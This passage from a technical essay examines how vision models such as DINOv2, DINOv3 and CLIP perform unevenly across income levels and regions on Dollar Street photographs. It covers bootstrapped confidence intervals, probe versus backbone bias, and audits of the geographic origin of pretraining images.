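The gap stated in a paper's prose can differ from the gap in its table. Oquab and colleagues write that DINOv2's performance drops by 25.7% in Africa compared with Europe, and that the difference between high-income and low-income households is 31.7%. Their table gives relative drops of 17.5% for Africa and 25.5% for low-income households, or 15.7 and 23.1 percentage points.

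The source of the error is unclear. The 25.7 is exactly ten more than the regional gap of 15.7 points and close to the relative drop for income, so it may be a typing mistake or a mix-up, but no equally simple mistake would produce 31.7. Dividing by the worse-served group's hit rate instead of the better-served group's gives 21.2% and 34.3%, so that doesn't explain the error either. The table is the better source. Siméoni and colleagues, including Oquab, reprinted its DINOv2 numbers unchanged in 2025 and described the gap between Africa and Europe as "more than 17%", which agrees with the table.

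The DINOv3 paper makes what appears to be a smaller mistake by comparing a gap in points with a relative drop. The 23% drop it reports for low-income homes is relative. For Africa, it reports a relative difference of "over 14%", against "more than 17%" for DINOv2, but 14.0 is DINOv3's gap in points and its relative drop is 15.4%. The regional gap fell from 15.7 to 14.0 points, or from 17.5% to 15.4% in relative terms, which is a smaller improvement than the text suggests.

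Siméoni and colleagues also call DINOv3's results for medium-income and high-income homes comparable. The hit rates are 85.7% and 90.9%, a gap of 5.2 points. The classifier misses 14.3% of photographs from medium-income homes and 9.1% from high-income homes, so it fails about 1.6 times as often for medium-income homes, which make up most of the homes in the test.

### How much of a difference is noise?

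The 62 low-income homes represent hundreds of millions of others, and each backbone would have scored somewhat differently if Gapminder's photographers had visited 62 different families. Goyal and colleagues considered this when they chose broad groups over countries, noting that single countries have too few households for meaningful confidence intervals. The 289 homes are spread over 54 countries, or about five per country. The tables in the SEERv2, DINOv2 and DINOv3 papers still give no confidence intervals for any group.

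A few unusual homes can change the average a lot. DINOv2's hit rate for low-income homes is 67.4%. Suppose three of the 62 homes have dark, cluttered photographs and hit rates of 20%. Without those three homes, the average would be 69.8%. That 2.4-point change is larger than DINOv3's 2.2-point lead over DINOv2 on low-income homes.

Bootstrapping is a standard way to estimate this uncertainty from the data at hand. It imitates the act of choosing families again:

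1. Compute a hit rate for each home, as in the Goyal protocol.
2. Draw 62 homes at random from the 62 low-income ones, returning each to the pool after drawing it. Some homes will come up two or three times and others not at all.
3. Draw 50 homes from the 50 high-income ones in the same way.
4. Average the hit rates in each draw and calculate the gap in points, the relative drop and the error ratio.
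5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the results is the 95% interval for each measure.

The confidence interval should come from resampling homes rather than photographs. Resampling photographs would make the interval too narrow because about 3,300 pictures from low-income homes would count as independent evidence, even though 53 of them may show the same dim room and the same few belongings.

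The published tables do not include results for single homes, so the exact intervals are unknown, but a rough calculation shows their likely size. The standard error of a group's average is approximately the standard deviation of the homes' hit rates divided by the square root of the number of homes, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way. For a hit rate near 68% and 62 homes, the result depends on how much the homes differ:

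| Standard deviation among homes | 95% interval for the group's hit rate |
|---|---|
| 6.4 points (all homes equally hard, every photograph independent) | ± 1.6 points |
| 10 points | ± 2.5 points |
| 15 points | ± 3.7 points |
| 20 points | ± 5.0 points |

The first row is a lower limit, because the homes are in different countries and have incomes from $27 to $90, so they certainly differ by more than chance. A standard deviation of 15 points seems plausible for low-income homes, and perhaps 8 for high-income homes, where most hit rates must be near the top of the scale. With those values, DINOv2's income gap would be 23.1 points, give or take about 4.3, so the gap clearly exists. The error ratio would be anywhere from about 2.6 to 4.5, because its denominator is small and based on 50 homes. It is safer to read the rise from 3.0 to 3.4 as showing that the error ratio did not improve.

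Comparing two backbones is easier than this suggests, because both are tested on the same photographs. A home that is hard for DINOv2 is probably hard for DINOv3 too, so much of the random variation from the choice of homes cancels out. An auditor should therefore draw one set of homes in each round, score both backbones on it, and look at the interval for the difference between them.

How much cancels depends on how closely the two backbones' results correlate across homes. With a standard deviation of 15 points and a correlation of 0.9, the 2.2-point gain of DINOv3 over DINOv2 on low-income homes would have an interval of about ± 1.7 points, which excludes zero. With a correlation of 0.7, the interval would be ± 2.9 points, and the gain could be noise. The teams that ran the tests could settle the question by publishing one hit rate per home.

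Under the same assumptions, the 3.8-point narrowing of the income gap from SEERv2 to DINOv2 would lie outside the interval at either correlation, though only just at 0.7. The further 1.8-point narrowing from DINOv2 to DINOv3 would lie inside the interval at both, so it is too small to count as evidence that the gap is still closing.

Intervals are wider for smaller groups. Comparing incomes within Asia avoids confounding income with region, but leaves only 20 low-income and 17 high-income homes. Under the same assumptions, the interval for the Asian income gap is about ± 7.6 points, so the comparison can detect a large gap but can hardly rank two similar backbones. The method fails for the three high-income homes in Africa, because drawing three homes from three with replacement has only ten possible outcomes.

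The intervals matter when someone uses the 62 homes to draw conclusions about poor homes in general, which is the usual reason for running the test. They don't apply to a backbone's score on these particular photographs, which has no sampling error.

Bootstrapping over homes does not capture the randomness of training, since a network trained twice from different random starting points will not give identical hit rates. Goyal and colleagues tested one model for each set-up in their 2022 protocol paper and recommend that others use several. This is rarely practical for a large backbone. Oquab and colleagues estimate that reproducing the biggest DINOv2 model takes about 22,000 GPU-hours. However, an auditor can quickly retrain a linear probe on frozen features ten times. If the probe's hit rate for low-income homes moves by a point between runs, a one-point difference between two backbones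 is little evidence that one is better.

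## Separating the causes of a gap

A hit rate depends on the photographs, the objects in them, the list of labels, the probe and the backbone. Suppose a system fails to recognise a cooking fire in a photograph from Malawi. The picture may be too dark, or the fire may look unlike any stove in the training images. The label list may have no name that fits the fire. The probe's training set may have included only gas and electric stoves. Or the backbone may give the fire the same features as a candle. Pretraining data affects this last problem most directly, so a developer judging a set of pretraining images has to rule out the others first.

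### Are the photographs simply harder?

If photographs from one region were inherently harder to recognise, they would stay harder whatever images a network had trained on. *GeoNet* (Kalluri, Xu and Chandraker, 2023) trained the same type of network once on photographs from the United States and once on photographs from Asia, most of them from Flickr. The table shows how often each network's first guess was right.

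| Task | Trained on | Tested on US photographs | Tested on Asian photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | United States | 56.4% | 36.3% |
| Scenes | Asia | 21.0% | 49.6% |
| Objects | United States | 56.4% | 37.0% |
| Objects | Asia | 40.4% | 60.4% |

The geographic gap changes direction with the training images, so most of it comes from the model's unfamiliarity with the images. Nobody has tested the income gap by swapping training images in the same way, because no large training set of photographs from poor homes exists. The closest evidence comes from Gaviria Rojas and colleagues, who fine-tuned a network on Dollar Street and found about the same accuracy at every income level. Photographs from poor homes evidently contain enough information to identify the objects.

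Part of the American-Asian gap came from differences in class frequency, since railway stations are common in the Asian photographs and baseball stadiums in the American ones. Kalluri and colleagues built a balanced version with 200 to 300 images per class, which reduced the gap from 20.1 to 12.9 points for scenes and from 19.4 to 15.4 for objects. They attribute the rest to differences in backgrounds and object design. The American-trained network labelled a kitchen as an art studio because it relied on the background, and it located an oil lamp correctly but labelled it a bouquet. An auditor can separate these causes by cropping each photograph to the object. If the hit rate recovers, the errors came from the background or the object's small size.

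### The factor-annotation study

In *Exploring Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023), the published version of *Pinpointing*, Gustafson, Richards and colleagues looked for the visual differences that accompany errors on Dollar Street. For each class they chose three prototypes, the photographs that a network pretrained on the larger ImageNet classified correctly with the most confidence. Where no such photographs existed, they chose the prototypes by hand. Annotators from Indonesia compared about 13,700 photographs with the prototypes for their class and ticked any of 16 factors that set a photograph apart, including pose, background, colour, shape, texture, darker lighting, a smaller object and an object blocking the view. They ticked 3.2 factors per photograph on average.

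The network that selected the prototypes was more accurate on photographs of richer homes, so the prototypes probably show mostly those homes. The factors therefore describe how much a photograph differs from those an ImageNet-trained network classifies easily.

Annotators marked pose, background and pattern most often at every income level. Texture differed most between income groups, marked for 10.2% of photographs from low-income homes, 4.2% from medium-income homes and 2.0% from high-income homes.

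Gustafson and colleagues then tested CLIP without a probe, using the Dollar Street class names. Its hit rate was 66.9% for low-income homes, 83.4% for medium and 92.6% for high. To link factors to errors, they calculated

excess = (share of errors with the factor − share of photographs with the factor) / share of photographs with the factor

An excess of 0 means that the factor is as common among errors as among photographs in general, and an excess of 1 means that it is twice as common. (They call this quantity an error ratio, but it is unrelated to the error ratio between income groups.)

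| Group | Factors most linked to CLIP's errors, with excess |
|---|---|
| All photographs | Texture 0.88, blocked by an object 0.76, smaller object 0.73 |
| Low income | Texture 1.7, blocked by an object 1.2, darker 0.9 |
| High income | Smaller object 2.8 |
| Africa | Texture 1.6, blocked by an object 0.9, darker 0.8 |
| Americas | Smaller object 1.2, multiple objects 0.3 |
| Europe | Smaller object 2.8, multiple objects 0.7 |

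For medium-income homes, the excess for texture was 0.6. Asia resembled the overall pattern. Networks with different designs and training methods made errors linked to much the same factors.

The excess of 1.7 for texture in low-income homes means that texture is 2.7 times as common among CLIP's errors there as in some reference set. If that set were the low-income photographs, the errors from all three income groups would have an overall excess of about 1.7, but the published figure is 0.88. The numbers fit together if the reference set is the whole collection, in which about 4.8% of photographs have the texture label. In that case, texture appears in about 13% of CLIP's errors on low-income homes and in 10.2% of all photographs from those homes, so it is only 1.3 times as common among the errors. Most of the 1.7 would then reflect how common unusual textures are in poor homes. The choice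 of reference set probably matters less for blocked views and dark lighting, because the frequency of most factors differed little between income groups.

The study also found that the drop in accuracy was about three times as large for classes whose factors differed most between income groups as for classes whose factors differed least. Roofs, ceilings and nappies varied a lot between poor and rich homes, while phones and pens varied little. The published version notes that these associations do not establish causes.

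Gustafson and colleagues tried to rule out two other explanations. Resolution in dots per inch had almost no correlation with accuracy, but it does not measure blur, darkness or clutter. The number of ImageNet photographs in a class correlated weakly with accuracy, between 0.10 and 0.22 depending on the network. That count includes photographs from everywhere, so it does not show how many stoves from poor homes a network saw in training.

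They tested one remedy, a network trained by a published method to rely less on texture, and compared it with a standard network trained on the same 1,000 ImageNet classes.

| Photographs | Standard network | Less reliant on texture |
|---|---|---|
| All | 32.2% | 33.0% |
| Low income, texture ticked | 25.2% | 29.3% |
| Africa, texture ticked | 18.6% | 21.6% |
| Asia, texture ticked | 24.4% | 25.0% |

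The 4.1-point gain applies to about a tenth of the low-income photographs, so it would raise the hit rate for low-income homes by about 0.4 points if the other photographs were unaffected. That gain is also based on at most about 16 photographs. Texture may be a weakness of these networks, but this remedy would barely change the income gap.

### When the label is wrong

Annotators could also reject Dollar Street's own label, and did so for 2,476 photographs, or 18.1%. Gustafson and colleagues showed these photographs again to annotators from several continents. Even people from the region where the photograph was taken rejected the label 49.1% of the time, compared with 46.8% for people from elsewhere. The similar rates suggest that local knowledge explains little of the disagreement. In this second round, annotators rejected "toilet paper" in 88.4% of judgements, "refrigerators" in 83.5%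 and "toothbrushes" in 79.3%. They gave alternatives such as "leaf" for toilet paper because Dollar Street labels objects by use.

The released annotations record whether the annotator accepted each label, so an auditor can remove the photographs with disputed labels and recompute the gap. Any part of the gap that disappears came from those labels or from the unusual objects that often have them. To isolate the effect of how class names are worded in a zero-shot test, the auditor can change only the names, as Nwatu and colleagues did.

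### Scenes across incomes

A system that answers in its own words is a useful comparison because it has no fixed label list. In *Digital Divides in Scene Recognition*, Michelle Greene and colleagues used photographs of rooms in Dollar Street homes to test six networks that choose among 365 scene categories, along with GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that they asked to name each place freely.

All six networks did worse on the Dollar Street photographs than on their usual test images. ResNet-50 had the right category among its top five predictions for 62% of the Dollar Street photographs, compared with 85% on its standard benchmark. Accuracy rose with household income. Across the networks, 27% of results included a label such as "slum", "jail cell" or "ruin" among the top five, and these labels were more common for poorer homes.

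GPT-4V was right for 43% of photographs from countries with a low Human Development Index (a United Nations score for income, health and education) and for 91% from countries with a very high one. A fixed label list therefore cannot explain the whole gap. Once the analysis accounted for family income, the country's index no longer had a significant effect.

Many of GPT-4V's misses were vague answers such as "room" or "dwelling". It gave vague answers for 37% of photographs from low-index countries and 5% of those from very-high-index countries. If all of these counted as misses, it gave specific wrong answers for about 20% and 4%, respectively. Some of the 48-point gap may therefore come from how cautiously the model answers.

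Greene and colleagues also collected Airbnb listings, where hosts have a reason to tidy and light their rooms. In a labelled sample of 887 photographs from 12 countries, GPT-4V's accuracy ranged only from 79% in low-index countries to 82% in very-high-index ones. The smaller gap could come from better photographs or from better-off homes, since the poorest families rarely advertise on Airbnb. Among 570 labelled photographs from seven counties in the United States and Puerto Rico, GPT-4V's accuracy rose from 80% in poorer counties to 91% in richer ones. Income seems to matter within one country too, although seven counties is a small sample.

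### How a probe can miss a wood fire

Most published Dollar Street results use a classifier trained on ImageNet, which can fail on a wood fire even when the backbone represents it well. Suppose a backbone outputs three numbers, which are high for bright metal, flames and a cooking pot respectively. ImageNet's stove photographs show clean metal stoves, and its candle photographs show flames. Pots are rare in both, so the classifier gives the third number a weight of zero. Its weights are (2, −1, 0) for stove and (−1, 2, 0) for candle.

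| Photograph | Features | Stove score | Candle score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas stove | (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) | 1.7 | −0.7 | stove |
| Candle | (0.1, 0.9, 0.0) | −0.7 | 1.7 | candle |
| Wood fire under a pot | (0.1, 0.9, 0.9) | −0.7 | 1.7 | candle |

The third number is 0.9 for the fire and 0.0 for the candle, so the backbone separates them clearly. The probe ignores that number because it did not help in training. If the developer adds labelled photographs of wood fires, the weights might become (2, −1, 3) for stove and (−1, 2, −2) for candle. The fire then scores 2.0 as a stove and −0.1 as a candle, and the probe still labels the other two photographs correctly.

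A gap can come from the probe or from the backbone. In probe bias, the frozen features distinguish a fire from a candle, but the classifier trained on them still confuses the two. Local labels can correct this. In backbone bias, the fire and the candle have nearly the same features. Both biases produce the same error in an ordinary test, and published income gaps measured with ImageNet-trained classifiers mix the two.

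### One probe for rich and poor homes

A probe can also widen a gap when its training photographs are balanced. Bell and Sagun, in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, compared two ways of training. First they trained a separate model for each group and measured the difference in accuracy between the groups. Then they trained one model on both groups together and measured the difference again. The amplification factor is

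k = gap with one shared model / gap with separate models

If separate models are right for 60% of photographs from poor homes and 80% from rich ones, and a shared model is right for 58% and 84%, the gap grows from 20 to 26 points, so k = 26 / 20 = 1.3. Bell and Sagun attribute amplification to neural networks' known tendency to learn simple patterns first, which favours the group that is easier to learn.

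The Dollar Street experiment used 138 classes and four income groups with equal numbers of photographs. It trained a single layer on the features of a frozen network pretrained on ImageNet. This shared layer generally produced a wider gap between the poorest quarter of the data and the other quarters than separate layers did. With the shared layer, the richest quarter's lead over the poorest grew, but its differences from the two middle quarters shrank slightly.

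This result is limited because the groups had equal numbers of photographs but different mixtures of classes, and because ImageNet pretraining may have made the features worse for poor homes. Bell and Sagun accept that the pretraining could explain why those homes are harder to classify, but argue that it cannot explain why shared training widens the gap. Their controlled tests on small images support the effect but show that it depends on the model, with a factor of about 1.19 for one network and about 0.84 for a simpler one.

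A separate test on photographs of faces reduced the gap by adding training images of the group the model did worst on, until that group had 1.6 times as many as the others. Showing the model the group's existing images twice as often reduced the gap less. A developer with a balanced set of household photographs may therefore still need extra ones from poor homes.

### The decisive test

To separate probe bias from backbone bias, train the probe on local photographs with local labels and measure again:

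1. Run the ImageNet and Dollar Street photographs through the frozen backbone and store the features.
2. Train a probe on the ImageNet features and record the hit rate for each income bucket.
3. Divide the Dollar Street homes into five sets. Train a new probe on four sets and test it on the fifth, rotating until every home has served as a test home. Keep each home in one set, or the probe may learn to recognise particular kitchens.
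4. Give both probes the same number of training images per class, and take the local ones equally from the three buckets.
5. Train a further probe on low-income homes alone, to check for the amplification that Bell and Sagun describe.
6. Compare the gaps and the low-income hit rates.

If the gap nearly closes, the original probe was the main cause. If it hardly moves, the backbone is probably the main cause, provided the probe had enough examples. The 62 low-income homes in the Goyal version supply about 35 photographs per class on average, with about 28 of them available for training in each round. Repeating the test with half as many training homes would help show whether that is enough. If the hit rate is higher with all the training homes than with half, a shortage of labels may explain part of the remaining gap.

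Ramaswamy and colleagues ran a regional version with a frozen backbone. Replacing most of the probe's ImageNet training photographs with GeoDE ones reduced the gap between Europe and Africa from 7.2 to 3.3 points. Africa's accuracy rose from 62.7% to 86.7%, so the frozen features contained much information that the first probe had not used. But some of the gain comes from matching the style of the test photographs. A linear classifier could use the features to distinguish GeoDE photographs from Dollar Street ones 96.1% of the time. As a control, Ramaswamy and colleagues added GeoDE photographs from one region at a time. Accuracy for that region rose more than accuracy for Europe, which suggests that local content helped in addition to the shared style.

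A remaining gap can also come from how the probe reads the backbone's features. Many backbones output features for each small square of an image, and developers often average these into one list. If an object covers five of 256 squares, averaging gives it about 2% of the weight. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan, 2026) compared ways of reading one frozen backbone. In synthetic scenes full of distracting shapes, probes on whole-image features answered at most 3.5% of paired questions correctly, while a probe that learned which squares to weight answered 93.5%. On natural photographs, whole-image probes scored about 4% and the learned weighting scored 17%. A probe given the relevant location reached 33%. The study did not involve income or geography, but small objects in crowded rooms pose a similar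 problem.

A model's text output can also omit information that its features contain. In *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (2026), linear probes on frozen features estimated joint angles with an average error of 6.1 degrees, compared with 20.0 degrees for the models' written answers. A gap measured from a chatbot's replies is therefore weak evidence about its vision backbone.

### Symptoms and likely causes

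| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Misses concentrate in dark, cluttered or distant shots at every income | Photographs | Crop and brighten the images, then retest |
| The gap is wide for roofs and small for phones and pens | Objects that look different in poor homes | Add local examples to the probe |
| People reject the labels of many missed photographs | Label list | Remove disputed photographs or change the class names |
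| The gap closes with a probe trained on local labels | Original probe | Repeat on homes from another collection |
| Separate probes for each income group give a smaller gap | Shared probe | Add or repeat photographs from poor homes |
| A probe on the separate squares does much better than one on their average | Way of reading the features | Use that probe for every income group |
| The gap survives all these checks | Backbone | Compare backbones with different pretraining data |

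Several causes can act at once. For example, an unfamiliar object may cause errors through the probe, the backbone or both, so the table lists the local-label test for that case.

### What better pretraining data can change

Better pretraining data can remove backbone bias. If a backbone gives wood fires and candles the same features, the remedy is to pretrain or fine-tune it on images from which it can learn the difference.

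More diverse pretraining data can also reduce probe bias indirectly. A backbone trained on images of many kinds of kitchen might give a wood fire features closer to those of a gas stove, so that even an ImageNet-trained probe could recognise the fire. An ImageNet probe is therefore a fair test for a developer who will have no local labels. A developer who can collect some can retrain the probe, which takes much less compute than retraining the backbone.

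Pretraining on dark and cluttered photographs may help a backbone handle them better, but no training data can recover an object that the picture does not show.

Pretraining cannot fix wrong labels. A backbone that recognises a leaf perfectly will still be marked wrong when the label is "toilet paper", unless the probe has learned to pair the two. Wrong labels therefore limit the hit rate, and the limit is lower for poor homes if wrong labels are more common there. The limit is the same for two backbones tested on the same photographs, with the same labels and identically trained probes. Comparing their scores can still show which backbone works better for poor homes, even when the size of each backbone's gap between rich and poor homes is uncertain.

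## Tracing the gap to where pretraining images come from

Web-scale image collections rarely record the country where a photograph was taken, let alone the income of the household it shows. Auditors infer the country from indirect clues such as geotags and captions, which are scarcer for some places than for others. They consistently estimate that North America and Europe supply most of the images and Africa very few. It is harder to show that this imbalance causes the gap in hit rates, because wealth also changes photographs in other ways.

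### Geotags

A geotag is a latitude and longitude that a phone or a user attaches to a photograph. Auditors can request geotags from Flickr for datasets that use its photographs, such as COCO and Open Images, but most of the photographs have none. *Segment Anything* (Mintun, Ravi and colleagues, 2023) reports finding locations for 24% of COCO's training images and 18% of those in Open Images.

This does harm mainly because geotags are rarer in some countries than in others. Naggita, LaChance and Xiang (2023), in *Flickr Africa*, searched Flickr for the names of 54 African countries and four European ones. They found geotags on 26% of the results for Cape Verde but only 7% for Rwanda. Switzerland and Sierra Leone have similar populations, but the search returned about 10 times as many photographs for Switzerland and 18 times as many with geotags. An audit of geotags alone would therefore exaggerate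 the difference.

Searching by country name also introduces errors. Only 5% of the geotagged results for "Chad" came from Chad, while 55% came from the United States, where Chad is also a man's name.

Even a correct geotag does not show whether a photograph depicts ordinary life. Crowdworkers judged that about 90% of a sample of African photographs showed public places. In the sample from Sierra Leone, visitors took about 2.7 times as many photographs as residents, based on the home locations on their Flickr profiles. Naggita and colleagues found 7,303 geotagged photographs from Sierra Leone, covering 18 years. If the 90% figure holds there, only about 700 of them show homes.

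### Captions

Collections such as LAION pair each image with text from its web page, and the text sometimes names a place. Simple methods often misread this text. "Buffalo" can be a city or an animal, and there is a Cambridge in both England and Massachusetts. When Mintun and colleagues inferred countries from captions, they looked for a matching country before a matching province, so a photograph captioned "Georgia" counted for the country even if it came from the US state.

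Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Images Come From?*, compared several methods on 5,000 LAION captions they had labelled by hand and on 1,665 Wikipedia sentences that mention cities in ten countries with small economies, such as Botswana and Yemen. In the table, precision is the share of a method's country guesses that are right, and recall is the share of place mentions for which it finds the right country.

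| Method | LAION captions: precision | LAION captions: recall | Small economies: precision | Small economies: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software that tags place names | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Language model | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Language model with a place-name database | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The tagging software missed far more places in small economies than in ordinary web captions, so an audit that relied on it would probably understate those countries' share. The language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did about equally well on both.

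A caption that names no place can't be used to locate its image. In Re-LAION, a cleaned version of LAION's English captions, 55% of captions named no place, as did 58% in two other large collections, DataComp-1B and CC12M. The share was 82% to 88% for kitchens, compared with 17% to 31% for hotels. A caption audit of kitchens therefore covers only 12% to 18% of images. Many of the captions that do name a place may come from property and holiday listings, which would skew the sample towards comfortable homes.

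*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) uses a cruder method, counting country names in the captions of an earlier LAION release. China comes first with 1.78 million images and the United States third, although the United States leads among images that show a person. Captions of American scenes often name a city or state instead of the country, and "china" also means porcelain, so the ranking probably reflects wording as much as where the images come from. Basu and colleagues, using the language model and database, found that the United States and the United Kingdom were the most common countries in all three of their English collections.

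### Web addresses and the images themselves

A web address ending in .ke suggests that an image comes from Kenya, but a Kenyan shop may display a manufacturer's photograph taken in China, and a .com address isn't tied to any country. Basu and colleagues considered addresses too noisy to use. *No Classification without Representation* (Shankar, Halpern and colleagues, 2017) combined them with surrounding text and other metadata, accepting some noise in the result without measuring it.

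Some models guess the country from the picture alone. Basu and colleagues tested five of them on LAION images whose captions named a place. The most precise model was right in 77% of its guesses and found the right country for 61% of the images. They could not check the models on images without a place name in the caption. These include most photos of kitchens, which usually show fewer clues to the country than photos of streets.

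Another approach is to ask how closely web images resemble photographs of known origin. Ignat, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Annotations on a Budget*, combined GeoDE and Dollar Street into a set of 80,801 photographs covering 94 topics and 52 countries. For each topic and country, such as toothbrushes in Malawi, they averaged the image features and compared the result with the average for web images of the same topic:

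similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where a is the country's average and b the web average. The value is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Ignat and colleagues did this with three backbones and flagged a pair of topic and country if its similarity was below average for all three. They flagged 422 of 1,501 pairs. These included more than half of the topics for Nepal, Nigeria, the Philippines and Indonesia, and none for France or Austria. Photographs from the United States mostly resembled the web images.

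*Uplifting Lower-Income Data* (Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea, 2025) cites this finding as showing that LAION-5B, the full collection of 5.85 billion images, closely resembles data from Western countries such as the United States and Canada. But the 2024 study compared against about 1,000 ImageNet images per topic and about 200 from LAION-400M, and LAION supplied images for at most 64 topics. LAION therefore accounts for no more than about an eighth of the comparison set, so the finding mostly describes ImageNet.

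The method also measures resemblance, which is only weakly related to geography. The cut-off is an average, so some pairs would fall below it with any web collection. The study flagged American photographs of clothes and makeup because web images show these on people and home photographs show them in drawers. Identical toothbrushes had low similarity when one stood in a plastic cup and another lay on a piece of wood. Ignat and colleagues also found almost no correlation (−0.01) between the distance between two countries and the similarity of their photographs. Tunisia's photographs, for example, were more similar to Bolivia's than to Austria's.

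### What the collections contain

Shankar and colleagues at Google found locations for about 2 million of the 9 million images in Open Images. More than 32% of these came from the United States and 60% from six countries in North America and Europe. China supplied 1% and India 2%. They located a smaller share of the images in ImageNet, and about 45% of those came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India.

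The percentages apply to the full datasets only if the images with known locations are typical of the rest. About 640,000 images in Open Images were identifiably American. The American share of the whole dataset could therefore range from 7%, if none of the other 7 million images were American, to 85%, if all of them were. Neither extreme is plausible, but the estimate depends heavily on the assumption.

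Mintun and colleagues compared COCO and Open Images with SA-1B, a collection of 11 million photographs that Meta licensed from a company that works directly with photographers. The table gives each group's share of the images whose location the researchers could determine.

| Origin | SA-1B | COCO | Open Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 2.8% | 3.0% | 1.7% |
| Asia and Oceania | 36.2% | 11.4% | 14.3% |
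| Europe | 49.8% | 34.2% | 36.2% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 3.5% | 3.1% | 5.0% |
| North America | 7.7% | 48.3% | 42.8% |
| High-income countries | 54.0% | 89.1% | 87.5% |
| Middle-income countries | 45.0% | 10.5% | 12.0% |
| Low-income countries | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0.5% |

SA-1B has roughly four times COCO's share of images from middle-income countries, mainly because it has more from Asia. Its share of African images is no higher than COCO's, even though Africa has about 18% of the world's people. In absolute numbers, however, SA-1B has about 300,000 African images, compared with about 590 among the COCO images with known locations.

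For the income rows, Mintun and colleagues assigned each image the World Bank income level of its country, so a photograph of a wealthy household in Nairobi counts as middle-income. Flickr's geotags allow a finer estimate. Naggita and colleagues matched them to a map of relative wealth within each African country and found that most images came from areas of middling wealth and the fewest from poor areas.

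Basu and colleagues ran the most recent large audit of three web collections that developers use to train image–text models. They took up to a million captions for each of 20 common subjects, including houses, kitchens, roads and flags, and removed images that did not show the subject. Among captions that named a place, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada together accounted for 48%, Africa for 3.8% and South America for 1.8%. Twelve of the fifteen most common countries were the same in all three collections, so switching between them is unlikely to change the geographic mix much.

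### Why the correlation is weak evidence

Africa has both a small share of the images and the lowest hit rates, which is consistent with the shortage causing the errors but also with several other explanations.

Basu and colleagues report that a country's share of the images correlates strongly with its total GDP (0.82 across the three collections) and conclude that wealthier countries appear more often. But in Re-LAION, the correlation with GDP per person is only 0.22. Country-level correlations are weak evidence about the income gap, because a collection could contain many images from India, which has a large economy, but few from its many poor households.

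Objects also vary more in poor homes, as Nwatu and colleagues found with Dollar Street's "toilet paper" photographs. A hundred such photographs from rich homes might give a backbone 100 examples of one kind of object, while 100 from poor homes might give it 20 examples of each of five kinds. Equal numbers of images could therefore still produce unequal hit rates.

More images from a country may not bring more variety. Basu and colleagues estimated how many effectively distinct images each country had for each subject, and found that this correlated only moderately (0.54) with the country's number of images. Norway had more images than Mexico but less variety, because Norwegian images mostly showed mountains, scenic views and bridges. More images of that kind would do little to help a backbone recognize Norwegian kitchens.

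Shankar and colleagues tested classifiers trained on the collections they audited. They asked people in Hyderabad to find images of bridegrooms from their own communities, and the ImageNet classifier often labelled these as chain mail. This suggests that the geography of the training images may matter, but the study did not retrain a classifier on a different mix of images, so it could not separate the effect of geography from other differences between the photographs.

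Experiments that change the training images provide stronger evidence. GeoNet trained networks on either American or Asian photographs, and each network did better on photographs from its own region, but the networks learned from labelled examples of the classes in the test. Pretraining on Instagram images instead of ImageNet changes far more than geography, and so does choosing different seed sets for a collection like LVD-142M, which Meta assembled for DINOv2.

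### An experiment with satellite images

Kaur, Purohit and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrain Where?*, varied only the geography of the pretraining data, using images from the Sentinel-2 satellites. They built six collections that each covered one continent and a seventh drawn equally from all six. Each of the seven had about 700,000 images, centred on random points on land. The same satellites photograph every continent, so differences between cameras cannot explain the results.

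They pretrained the same network on each collection with a self-supervised method that hides 75% of every image and trains the network to reconstruct it. They then froze the backbone and trained linear probes on fewer than 5,000 labelled images per task. The table shows accuracy at classifying scenes such as solar farms and crop fields, and the R² for predicting population density, where 1 is a perfect prediction. The last column gives scene accuracy after fine-tuning the whole network. All test sets were balanced across continents.

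| Pretraining images | Scenes, frozen | Population density, frozen (R²) | Scenes, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 33% | 0.23 | 66% |
| North America | 32% | 0.22 | 63% |
| South America | 27% | 0.20 | 62% |
| Asia | 27% | 0.20 | 60% |
| All continents equally | 23% | 0.17 | 54% |
| Oceania | 23% | 0.14 | 46% |
| Africa | 15% | 0.08 | 30% |
| None (random weights) | 12% | 0.03 | 22% |

The balanced collection came fifth of seven. Pretraining on images from the same continent as the test images did not help much either. The ranking on each continent's scenes was much the same as in the table, and local pretraining beat European pretraining only in North America. Every backbone, whatever its pretraining images, scored highest on African scenes and lowest on European ones. An auditor who saw only the test scores by continent would have misjudged which training images were useful.

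Kaur and colleagues looked for a property that could explain the ranking. For each image and each band, meaning a range of wavelengths such as red or near-infrared, they sorted the pixel values into 100 bins and calculated the entropy

H = −Σ p_k log p_k

where p_k is the share of pixels in bin k. A stretch of bare sand falls into a few bins and has a low value, while a patchwork of fields, roads and roofs has a high one. The average was 1.61 for the African collection and 2.46 for the European one. Across ten pretraining collections, including three published earlier, entropy had a correlation of 0.84 with performance, compared with 0.42 for how evenly a collection covered the continents.

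That explanation has the same weakness as the correlations for photographs. Kaur and colleagues did not vary entropy while holding the continent fixed, and they acknowledge that ten collections are few. They also appear to have pretrained only once per collection, so their confidence intervals cover the choice of labelled images but not the randomness of pretraining. An earlier study from 2025, with four of the same researchers, found that balanced collections often did better than regional ones, so the matter is unsettled even for satellite images.

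The main lesson of the experiment for household photographs is that an equal number of images per region shouldn't be the goal. Adding images from a neglected region may not help if they contain little for a network to learn from, which could be true of tourists' landscape photos.

The finding that Europe alone was enough probably does not carry over to photographs of homes. A field in France and a field in Kenya have similar colours and textures from above, so a network can learn about one from the other. A chewing stick has no close counterpart in a Swedish bathroom, and even detailed photographs of gas hobs do not show a pot on three stones over a fire. Photographs of poor homes may not have low entropy either, since small, crowded rooms can be full of detail, while random points in Africa include a lot of desert. The experiment also did not vary income, which is associated with larger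 differences than region on Dollar Street.

### What would settle it for photographs

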